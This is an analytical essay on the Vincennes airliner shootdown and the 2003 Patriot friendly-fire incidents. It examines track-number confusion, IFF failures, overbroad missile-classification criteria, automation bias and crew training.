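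The tapes support part of this story. At 0652Z, an operator at a console called FC-1 selected track 4474 for five seconds. That number then belonged to another aircraft, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots. He and at least six others had called up the airliner under the same number five minutes earlier, so it would have been a natural number to type. The other aircraft's speed was very close to the 445 and 450 knots that two operators remembered. Another operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, which is 3,600 feet above the airliner's altitude on the tape but within 100 feet of the other aircraft's.

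Other details count against the theory that the operator was reading another aircraft's track. The readout that showed altitude and speed also showed range and bearing. He would have had to miss that his track was 110 miles away to the south-east, when the aircraft everyone was worried about was less than 25 miles away to the north-north-east. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after he selected it, no later than about 0653:45Z. After that, the tactical information coordinator reported a descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles, and those ranges were the airliner's.

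The heavily redacted public version of the timeline does not include Rogers's question or any testimony from the operator at FC-1. The analysts also could not recover what Rogers, Golf Whiskey or the tactical action officer did at their own consoles, so one of them could have called up 4474 at another moment.

Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up on the data link only in the sense that no two aircraft shared the number 4131. This doesn't address Rogers's account, which is about the old number. Rogers says the team was briefed on the track numbers, but Roberts found no sign that the briefing was fully worked into the report.

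Thirty years later, the Naval History and Heritage Command retold Rogers's version as fact, including the operator's reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the evidence is not strong enough for that. The track number was probably reused, which may well explain the remembered speeds and the talk of a descent at around 20 miles. The reuse does little to explain the last 20 seconds, when the crew more likely confused range with altitude. Both mistakes could have happened, and people who had heard an early report of a dive would have been more ready to believe a later one.

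### What Dotterway made of the crew

Dotterway tried to prove the track-number story with statistics. In the airliner's recorded data, altitude rises in a nearly straight line as range falls, with a correlation of -0.997, where -1 would be perfectly straight. When she added the reading for 4474, the correlation weakened to -0.293. This shows that the reading came from a different aircraft, which was already obvious from its position 110 miles away, but not that anyone reported it as the airliner's. Roberts treats her argument sympathetically but was her thesis adviser, so this is not an independent check.

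The stronger argument in her thesis is about the organisation. She concluded that the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart mainly because the organisation lacked "negative feedback", and that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought. In systems theory, negative feedback is a correction that pushes a system back when it drifts, as a thermostat does. In the combat information centre, it would have been someone comparing a report with a readout and saying the report was wrong.

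Several people could have corrected the reports that the aircraft was descending. Golf Whiskey had the altitude readout, the radio operators were speaking the right altitudes, and the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had watched the track climb. Command by negation depended on such corrections, because Rogers could only overrule a mistake he knew about. Instead, each report of a descent was passed up uncorrected and made the next one easier to believe.

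This part of her argument does not depend on the A-6, because an error from confusing range with altitude would have gone uncorrected for the same reasons.

### What relying on the computer would have meant

Fogarty said Rogers might not have fired if he had used the data from Aegis as his sole source of tactical information, a condition people tend to drop when they repeat the remark. No captain could have done quite that, because the intelligence warnings and the aircraft's failure to answer the radio did not come from Aegis. A captain who trusted everything on his screen would also have trusted the F-14 tag, which a crew member had typed into the system.

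The remark makes more sense if it is about what the sensors measured. They showed an aircraft with a civil code, inside an airway, climbing steadily at less than 400 knots. But the aircraft was also flying straight at the ship, and nothing in the data would have removed the "assumed enemy" label that an operator had given it at the start. Carlucci agreed with Crowe that the crew would have treated such an aircraft as a potential threat anyway. The evidence seems to support little more than "might not have engaged." It also doesn't show that the ship's computer would have held fire if the decision had been automated.

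If the crew deferred to automation, someone must have accepted a wrong output from the machine. For the altitude, the only candidate is track 4474. If Rogers is right, an operator trusted a correct reading of the wrong aircraft after the system had changed a track number without alerting anyone. That would be automation bias, made worse by bad design, but the case for it would rest on five seconds at one console. Everyone above that operator would still have received the altitude by word of mouth.

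The people involved in the Vincennes shootdown deferred often, mostly to one another. Golf Whiskey deferred to the tactical information coordinator, Rogers deferred to Golf Whiskey, and Less deferred to Rogers.

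## How Patriot classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles

In the Patriot shootdowns, the mistake began in the software, which compared the radar tracks of allied aircraft with stored rules for recognising enemy missiles and put a missile symbol on the crew's screen. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew misidentified an airliner that the sensors had measured correctly.

Investigators can explain some of these mistakes much better than others. For the Tornado, the British had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries. For the F/A-18, US Central Command, which ran the war, released only a summary of its findings. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, reported that none of the data recorders in the battalion involved had been working. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US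 defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents of 2003 and warned that there was often too little data to show exactly what had failed.

### The Tornado's descent

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which gives the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry, times the shootdown at 2348 on 22 March. That was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, which is why accounts give different dates. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit.

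The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. According to the board, Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began descending towards its base.

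Anti-radiation missiles differ in speed, height and angle of approach, so one set of rules that catches all of them has to accept a wide range of flight paths. A fast jet descending towards an airfield near the battery can fit that range for a while. McCarthy (2013) similarly notes in a master's thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the Army stations Patriot units all over the world and needs them to recognise many kinds of missile. But this battery was in Kuwait to fight Iraq, and the board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on what Iraq was known to have.

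Nobody seems to have narrowed Patriot's anti-radiation missile criteria for the war, and the crews may not have known that the criteria were so broad. The U.S. Army's information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003) rated soldiers' general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data as "minimal". These data are tables of settings that crews load at startup and that affect how the system fights. It is unclear whether a crew could have changed the anti-radiation missile criteria through those tables.

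The classification was also provisional. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited:

- The board gave the crew about one minute to decide.
- Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study that drew on papers from the American inquiries, put the decision time at less than 10 seconds.
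- The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, counts three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft.

These probably measure different intervals. If the crew did have a minute, waiting for part of it might have saved the aircraft.

### The missing reply

The Tornado's failure to answer IFF queries affected the result twice. Missiles carry no transponder and never answer, and Patriot's criteria treated the lack of an answer as a sign of a missile. The crew then queried the track, got no answer and fired. Their query mostly repeated evidence that the software had already used, so it provided little independent check on the classification. The board concluded that a reply in Mode IV, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

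The ground crew tested Mode IV on Tornado ZG710 before engine start, and it worked. An RAF unit armed with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, neither reported nor logged a fault with the Tornado. That is weak evidence, because the board did not say that the unit had checked this flight. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission.

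The board ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator, who had checked the switches at the right times, had not switched the transponder off deliberately or by accident. It also learned that some power failures in the IFF equipment might not trigger a cockpit warning, so it decided that the most likely cause was a power supply failure that the crew could not see. This inference is reasonable, but the board reached it by elimination and recommended more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail.

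The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it communicated with battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might have made the codes harder to get, and it listed their absence as a contributory factor.

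That finding is hard to reconcile with the power failure. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have answered in Mode I either, so the codes would have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode IV. The board's summary does not specify how much of the transponder failed.

The missing data link probably did more harm than the missing codes, because it was the only source of information that did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. With it, the crew would have seen more of the aircraft around them, and the board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so the crew could have known that the track not answering IFF was one of a pair. McCarthy, who took his account of the accident largely from the British summary, concluded that the battery relied on a single source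 of identification, which failed.

### Who got the blame for the Tornado

Early accounts blamed the dead airmen. Riggs says soldiers in another Patriot battery first heard that the Tornado's crew was at fault, and published accounts later claimed that the crew had not turned on their IFF. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the crew had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. The board rejected the IFF claim and found that ZG710 had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. It criticised the procedures instead, because a route that took account of the Patriot batteries and their missiles' likely arcs might have been different.

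Central Command's explanation was much narrower than the British one. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports officials as saying that a failure in the aircraft's transponder caused Patriot to misidentify it. This is true but incomplete, because it omits the criteria that led Patriot to classify an aircraft with a silent transponder as a missile.

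The British explanation is more convincing because a silent transponder was not unusual. The Defense Science Board said that Mode IV had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many training exercises before it, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. A briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, quoted in Government Executive, rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". One reason was that so many radars queried the same aircraft that they overloaded its transponder. The people who set the criteria should therefore have expected some friendly aircraft not to answer.

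A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board had confirmed that the system performed as designed. This is close to right for the Tornado. The software seems to have applied its rules correctly, but those rules were too broad for the war.

### The F-16

The F-16 incident happened on Monday 24 March, a day earlier than Bertuccelli dated it. Central Command announced it on Tuesday, and the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that it happened on Monday, about 30 miles south of Najaf. After the Patriot radar locked on to him, the pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar.

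According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left their radar and launcher on automatic. Government Executive reported the same and added that the radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. The article did not report whether the software had classified the jet as a hostile aircraft or as a missile, so this case may not belong with the other two.

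It is also unclear why a battery on automatic did not shoot. The battery that later shot down the F/A-18 was on automatic only against ballistic missiles. If this battery had a similar setting and had classified the F-16 as an aircraft, it would have kept tracking the plane without firing. This is a guess, and the HARM may have arrived before the battery could fire.

Lock-ons like this seem to have been common. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, in which pilots describe taking evasive action and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. One F-16 pilot said the batteries were "locking us up on a regular basis". Pilots had reason to be angry by then, and a lock-on does not prove that the software had misclassified an aircraft. Still, their complaints suggest that the three incidents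 were among a much larger number of close calls.

The American F-16 pilot also made a mistake. The Defense Science Board said the battery was "believed to be" an enemy missile system, and the Air Force insisted that he hadn't known the radar was American. His anti-radiation missile hit the Patriot radar within two days of a Patriot crew firing at an anti-radiation missile that did not exist.

### The F/A-18

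Lieutenant Nathan White died near Karbala just after midnight on 2 April while flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post, which also designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.

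The investigators found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile and that it was a direct threat. According to the Post, the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to the summary quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked copy of an NBC story, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles were launched. This is closer to Hawley's account, in which an order to get ready became an order to fire.

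Riggs was with the battalion before the invasion and during its early part, but not on the night White died. His sources told him that the screens at Echo Battery, which fired, showed a very credible ballistic missile, unlike the false tracks the crew had seen before. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it. The display also gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo Battery's own position.

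### Whether the batteries' agreement meant anything

The two batteries' agreement was good evidence that they had detected a real object, which was White's aircraft, but much weaker evidence that the object was a missile. Both radars presumably fed the same kind of software with the same rules, so a flaw that made one battery classify an aircraft as a missile could easily make the other do the same.

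The second battery may also have known what the first had concluded. The command post had designated the track as a missile seconds before the second battery judged it, and the symbol on Echo's screen showed that others were tracking the target. Central Command's summary does not explain whether the second battery's software classified the track itself or received the classification over the network. Either way, the crew did not judge the track in isolation. The two reports that convinced Golf Whiskey on the Vincennes were similarly linked.

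The launch and impact points were not independent evidence either. A ballistic missile mostly coasts along a predictable arc, so a computer can use the part that the radar has seen to estimate where the missile was launched and where it will land. The points on Echo's screen were presumably calculated this way, which made them meaningless for an F/A-18, but to the crew they looked like more evidence of an attack.

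White's wingman was nearly shot down too. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles south of Echo saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire to look at the flight data. If the software classified both aircraft as missiles within a short time, the cause was probably something they had in common rather than a random glitch.

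### What may have turned the F/A-18 into a missile

Central Command did not explain how Patriot could classify a plane as a much faster missile. The best-supported possible explanation is poor track correlation. Track correlation is the process of deciding which radar returns, often from several radars, belong to the same object. If the software joins a return from one aircraft to a return from another a few miles away, it can calculate that a single object covered that distance in a second or two, faster than any aircraft could.

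Several people with knowledge of the system pointed to correlation, the matching of tracks from different sensors. The Defense Science Board said that this ability was "simply not there". Hawley listed "improperly correlated tracks" among the conditions resembling those of 2003 that kept recurring when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) included better correlation among its software improvements. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing, had reported in 1995 that different services and weapons used different algorithms for correlating tracks. But none of this shows that bad correlation produced the missile track on White's aircraft.

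One detail in Riggs's account does not fit easily with this explanation. His sources said that a soldier could press a tab called "track amplification data" to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the missiles had launched before anyone could check. If the tab would have shown an aircraft's speed, Patriot's computer, like the one on the Vincennes, held data that contradicted the label. But if bad correlation had given the track a false speed, the tab should have shown that false speed too. Riggs does not say what speed the southern battery's officers saw when they looked, so it is unclear which was the case.

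Patriot had displayed false missiles before it misidentified the F/A-18. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs and his crew watched missile symbols appear on the battalion's screens when nobody had fired anything. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting not to shoot, and soldiers told the crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Riggs also heard Raytheon's trainer explain that he couldn't reproduce the false tracks for training. This part of Riggs's account is stronger than the rest because he was there.

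A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks before the war. Army reviewers later wrote that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and that doing so could have minimised the problem. The September 2003 information paper describes the same failure to share information about anomalies across the theatre.

Hawley reported that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and crew training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could.

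### How many "missile" labels were real

When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles, software can classify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still be wrong in about half of its missile reports.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Patriot force sees 10,000 friendly tracks and 10 real missiles. Its software wrongly classifies one friendly track in 1,000 as a missile and recognises 95% of the real missiles. On average, it will produce 10 false missile labels (10,000 × 0.001) and 9.5 correct ones (10 × 0.95), so about 51% of its missile labels (10 of 19.5) will be wrong.

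The table varies these numbers, and all of them are invented.

| Case | False missile labels | Correct missile labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 friendly tracks, 10 missiles, 1 in 1,000 misclassified, 95% of missiles recognised | 10 | 9.5 | 51% |
| The same, but with 1,000 missiles | 10 | 950 | 1% |
| As in the first row, but with tighter criteria: 1 in 10,000 misclassified, 80% of missiles recognised | 1 | 8 | 11% |

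The second row roughly matches the war Patriot's designers had in mind. The Defense Science Board said that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. A crew that believes every missile label is nearly always right when there are a thousand missiles in the sky, but wrong half the time when there are ten, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases.

With the tighter criteria in the third row, the false labels almost disappear, but the force misses four missiles in twenty instead of one. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on what the missiles carry, and in 2003 American commanders feared chemical warheads. The choice was easier for anti-radiation missiles, because narrowing the criteria to the types Iraq might have had would have removed many false matches with little risk of missing a real missile.

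With the same numbers, the value of a second battery's report depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If they are, it will repeat the first battery's mistake only once in 1,000 times. When both report a missile, the chance that it is real then rises from 49% to about 99.9%, and firing seems very reasonable. But if the second battery always repeats the first one's mistake, because it has the same flaw or the same data, its report adds nothing and the chance stays at 49%. If it repeats half of the mistakes, the chance is about 64%. The people at Karbala acted as if the batteries' errors were nearly independent, but the second battery was probably much closer to always repeating the first one's mistakes.

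The imbalance between friendly aircraft and enemy missiles was greater in the real war than in the example. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Some 60 Patriot units were watching, and the Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even very rare errors were likely to cause a shootdown. Nobody has published the real rate of misclassification, but Riggs wrote that there were hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were only 200, about 96% of the ballistic missile labels were wrong, though the crews dismissed nearly all of the false ones. The share of wrong labels may have been even higher for anti-radiation missiles, because the British and American summaries do not mention any Iraqi ones in flight.

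An average rate also does not show which aircraft were in danger. The real errors probably clustered around aircraft that did not answer IFF, descended towards a battery or flew where several radars overlapped, whereas the example spreads them evenly over all friendly tracks. ZG710's transponder was not working and it was descending towards a crew with no data link, so its risk was far above the average.

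## Why Patriot crews accepted the classification

After the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, the crew could still have doubted the symbol, and the rules of engagement could have required more evidence before anyone fired. The best evidence on why neither happened comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation".

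Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train. Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, so the team did not analyse each operator's actions. One of the Army's investigators later told Hawley that his 1992 paper on automating air defence had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley's account is strong evidence of the warnings the Army ignored, but weaker evidence of what the crews were thinking.

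### An automatic system for heavy raids

The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. When Patriot was first fielded in 1984, as a defence against aircraft, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode, according to Hawley. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step.

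The Army was very confident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush told employees of Raytheon, the manufacturer, that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had shot down at most four of 47. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army's self-satisfaction led to complacency, and then to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been poor evidence that the software could tell a friendly aircraft from a missile.

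There was still a good case for automation in 2003. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Hawley supports automatic operation against a large salvo, where operators who trusted the system too little could get in its way. A large salvo gives crews many targets at once and very little time for each, but in 2003 the problem was mostly the lack of time. With nine missiles in 30 days, crews could have given each track their full attention, though only briefly.

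### From operating to supervising

Hawley's central argument is that automation changes people's work without removing it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how the crews of early air-defence guns found aircraft by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. In a Patriot battery, the computer does most of the detecting, classifying and ranking. The operators become "supervisory controllers", who watch an automatic process and step in when it goes wrong.

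Hawley argues that supervising the computer is harder than doing the work by hand. The computer handles the ordinary cases, which leaves people with the rare ones that it handles badly. To spot those, operators have to understand how the software classifies tracks and keep a mental picture of what is happening in the sky. But they get little of the practice that builds this understanding, because the computer does the ordinary work. People are also poor at staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

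Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than people, then rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this a catch-22 in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*.

According to Hawley, Patriot's designers paid little explicit attention to which tasks they were leaving to the operators or whether anyone could do them. The automation grew gradually over about two decades, so perhaps nobody had to decide at any one point whether to turn operators into supervisors.

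Boredom explains less about the shootdowns than Vane's question suggests. The Tornado was lost on only the third day of coalition airstrikes, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol and queried the track. They were alert enough to react but probably didn't know enough to judge whether the symbol made sense. Hawley similarly interprets the "one minute of panic" as a scramble to understand a situation the crew had only been monitoring.

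### Drills and inexperience

The British board of inquiry said that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators described the crews' culture in almost the same words, but added that the crews trusted the system "without question". Two inquiries with different interests therefore agreed that the crews' trust came from the Army.

The Army's own board, whose classified report Hawley quotes, criticised the training for "rote drills". Instructors taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to pack up and set up the equipment, as a series of steps to master. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every step and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Drills work well for setting up equipment because the job is much the same each time. But a false missile track requires someone to depart from the drill,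 and a crew that has learned nothing else will probably carry on with it.

The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while The Times described them as inexperienced. Both could be right, because the training covered generic threats rather than the ones Iraq posed and did not focus on identifying false alarms. The Army's board thought Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

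The Army also cut crews' training and experience after 1991, and it tended to put newcomers in the most important jobs, in the engagement control station and the battalion command post. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Other researchers estimate that expertise takes 10,000 hours. Both estimates come from general research on expertise, so they are only a rough guide to Patriot. But even in 2017, Hawley thought operators did not stay in these jobs long enough to become proficient.

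More experience might not have been enough. On the Vincennes, Golf Whiskey was the air-defence officer Rogers trusted most, yet he passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the readout in front of him. Experience with false tracks would probably have helped Patriot crews more than years of service. Soldiers in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had seen enough false tracks to dismiss nearly all of them, which doesn't fit well with "absolute trust in automation".

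The Army had missed several chances to fix the training. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-performance assessments of Patriot and found signs of trouble in test results from well before the war. Evaluators tended to dismiss them as isolated training problems to fix later, and the Army never addressed most of them. The assessments also never mentioned the Vincennes, even though specialists had discussed that shootdown widely and the two systems had much in common.

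### A missile aimed at the crew

The symbol on the screen of the battery that shot down the Tornado indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the crew. Waiting could get them killed if the symbol was right, while a mistaken shot would kill someone else, so even a soldier with little faith in the software had a strong reason to fire. The published findings don't include the crew's own account, so it is impossible to know how much fear influenced their decision.

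They also had very little time. Even if they had a minute, as the British board found, that was probably too short to get advice over the radio relay.

The Times reported that the Tornado was 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit, which it described as one minute's flying time. That would put the Tornado's speed at 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound, which seems unlikely for a jet descending to land. At 500 miles an hour, it would have taken nearly two minutes to reach the battery. The crew may therefore have had more time to wait than they would have had against a real missile. But to use that time they would have had to doubt the symbol, since they needed to hit a real missile well before it reached them.

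The rules of engagement made it easier to fire. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's job in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. If the software had shown the Tornado as an unknown aircraft, the crew would presumably have needed the Air Force's permission to shoot. Because the software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, the self-defence rule applied and the crew could fire without asking anyone.

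The British board concluded that these rules were "not robust enough" to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile and shot down in self-defence. The rules should have taken into account how likely the label was to be right and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a real missile will certainly destroy the battery if the crew hold fire. If losing the battery is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing makes sense only when the label is more likely to be right than wrong. If losing the battery is three times as bad, firing makes sense whenever the label has more than a one-in-four chance of being right.

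The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the whole war. If so, every anti-radiation missile label was wrong, and no sensible threshold would have justified a shot. The crew could not have known this on the third day, but the people who wrote the rules were much better placed to estimate how likely Iraqi aircraft were to get close enough to launch such a weapon.

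### What a crew could have used to disagree

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's computers calculated each object's altitude, speed and path, then displayed the resulting classification as an icon. As with altitude on the Vincennes, operators could see the icon at a glance but had to look elsewhere for the measurements. Riggs's sources described a tab for checking a target's speed. Nobody has published whether the crew that shot down the Tornado checked such measurements before firing.

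The table lists what they could have used to question the label.

| Evidence | Did the crew have it? | Could it have justified holding fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude | The computer did, but it is unclear what the crew saw | Only if they knew which values ruled out a missile, since the Tornado met the software's criteria |
| A change in flight path | Only if they waited | Yes, the software would probably have reclassified the track |
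| Routes for returning aircraft | Unclear | Possibly, since the Tornado followed the published speeds and heights |
| Other units' radar data | No, they had only the radio relay | Yes, it would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft |
| Which missiles Iraq had | Their training did not focus on this | Yes, if the Tornado's flight path did not match any of them |

The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and the British board did not say they were obliged to. They could presumably have held fire for any of these reasons. But they had been trained to engage early, and a crew trained that way will tend to see waiting as a mistake.

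The Army had a way to identify aircraft without relying on a transponder. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive urged crews to use "procedural methods", which means judging an aircraft by where and how it flies, and said that some air-defence skills had "atrophied". These methods might have saved the Tornado, which was flying as the published procedures required, but only if the crew knew those procedures and trusted them more than the symbol.

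The information that would have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown is harder to identify. In the official account, the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley accepted this account in 2007, but ten years later he wrote that interference between radar signals had created a missile track where there was no object. The interceptor then searched with its own radar seeker and found the F/A-18. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a longstanding critic of Patriot, also suspected interference from nearby batteries. He told MIT Technology Review that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach the jets.

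If Hawley's later account is right, a speed check might well have confirmed the false track, and the crew would have needed information from outside the Patriot radars, such as the position of the returning Navy jets, to catch the error. But the officers who held fire on White's wingman did so to look at the flight data, which suggests that the data could be useful. Neither account is certain enough to establish whether checking the data would have helped.

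### Blame, and what approval added

The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with the self-defence rules in force. It listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves, the firing doctrine and training, and the battery's isolation. None of the eight was a soldier's failure to follow procedure. The Ministry of Defence summary does not address negligence, although people sometimes describe the board as having found that the crew were not negligent. A person can follow the rules and still be careless, but it is hard to see what carelessness would mean here, since the crew queried the track and then did what they had been trained to do.

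The American findings were less consistent. The Army's board blamed inadequate training but also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley avoided putting too much blame on the operators and traced their mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The British board, which had no stake in his theory, pointed to many of the same causes. Its agreement matters because human-factors specialists tend to look for this kind of explanation, so Hawley's view alone would not settle the matter.

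Hawley's team counted automation bias among the main causes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes its effect as responsibility for control being "ceded to the machine". There is stronger evidence of this in the Army's culture than in the crew that shot down the Tornado. That crew had so little time and information that a sceptical crew might have fired too. Their case seems to fit nominal control at least as well as automation bias, though the training would have encouraged both.

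Hawley and colleagues say that positive human control requires "conscious problem solving and discernment", rather than going along with whatever the system recommends. The Tornado battery's crew could hardly meet that standard, because their only check was an IFF query. A simple program that queried the track and fired when it got no reply would have done the same. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", which matters for any rule that relies on human approval.

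Requiring a person to approve the shot would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew would have approved it. A rule requiring the crew to use part of the minute they had to check whether the track kept behaving like a missile might have saved it. That rule would have put crews in more danger from real anti-radiation missiles, and the Army would have had to decide in advance that the risk was worth taking.

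## What the Navy and the Army changed, and what later shootdowns show

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy worked to improve its displays and crews but left the authority to fire with the captain. After 2003, the Army took away Patriot units' authority to fire but changed their training much less. Neither service seems to have published much evidence on whether its changes worked, so later shootdowns are the best available test, though a rough one.

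### The Navy's changes after 1988

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and no change to the rules of engagement. According to the US Department of Defense inquiry, most of his proposals to the Navy concerned equipment and training.

He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way for the IFF range gate to follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would probably have helped more than the altitude alone, which Rogers would have had to compare with the previous reading from memory. The word "ascending" on the screen would have contradicted the people shouting that the aircraft was diving.

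For the crew, Fogarty wanted a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator and a Golf Whiskey who didn't also have to talk on the radio. He asked for a fleet-wide "identification matrix", an agreed way of weighing the evidence about unknown aircraft in crowded skies. He also suggested that some of the drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies. This was a good idea, because crews that train only against attackers don't practise holding fire.

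General Crist rejected two of Fogarty's other proposals. The first was to tell the Iranians that American ships would presume an aircraft crossing Iran's Gulf coast was harmless only if it was above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, so the rule would have protected it only if the pilot had climbed much higher before leaving the coast. Crist said the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter. The second proposal was a new radio warning that would start with the aircraft's own Mode III code, position, altitude and course, so that a pilot could tell it was for him. Crist thought the revised wording from Less's command was already adequate.

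In August 1988 Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests to check that they were ready for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The tests probably addressed the wrong problem. They might have screened out someone unusually prone to panic, but the false reports on the Vincennes spread because capable people believed one another. The published recommendations also did not explain how the Navy would find out whether the new displays or the tests had made a mistaken shootdown less likely.

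### Tactical decisions under stress

In 1990, the Navy started a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) because of the Vincennes shootdown. Psychologists put teams through simulated air-defence problems, with too many tracks and too little time, and tested ways of helping them.

The main measured result was that coordination training improved teams' performance. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty described training teams to recognise signs of stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams did better than before and better than a control group. In one version of the training, the leader also gave the team short, regular summaries of the situation as he understood it.

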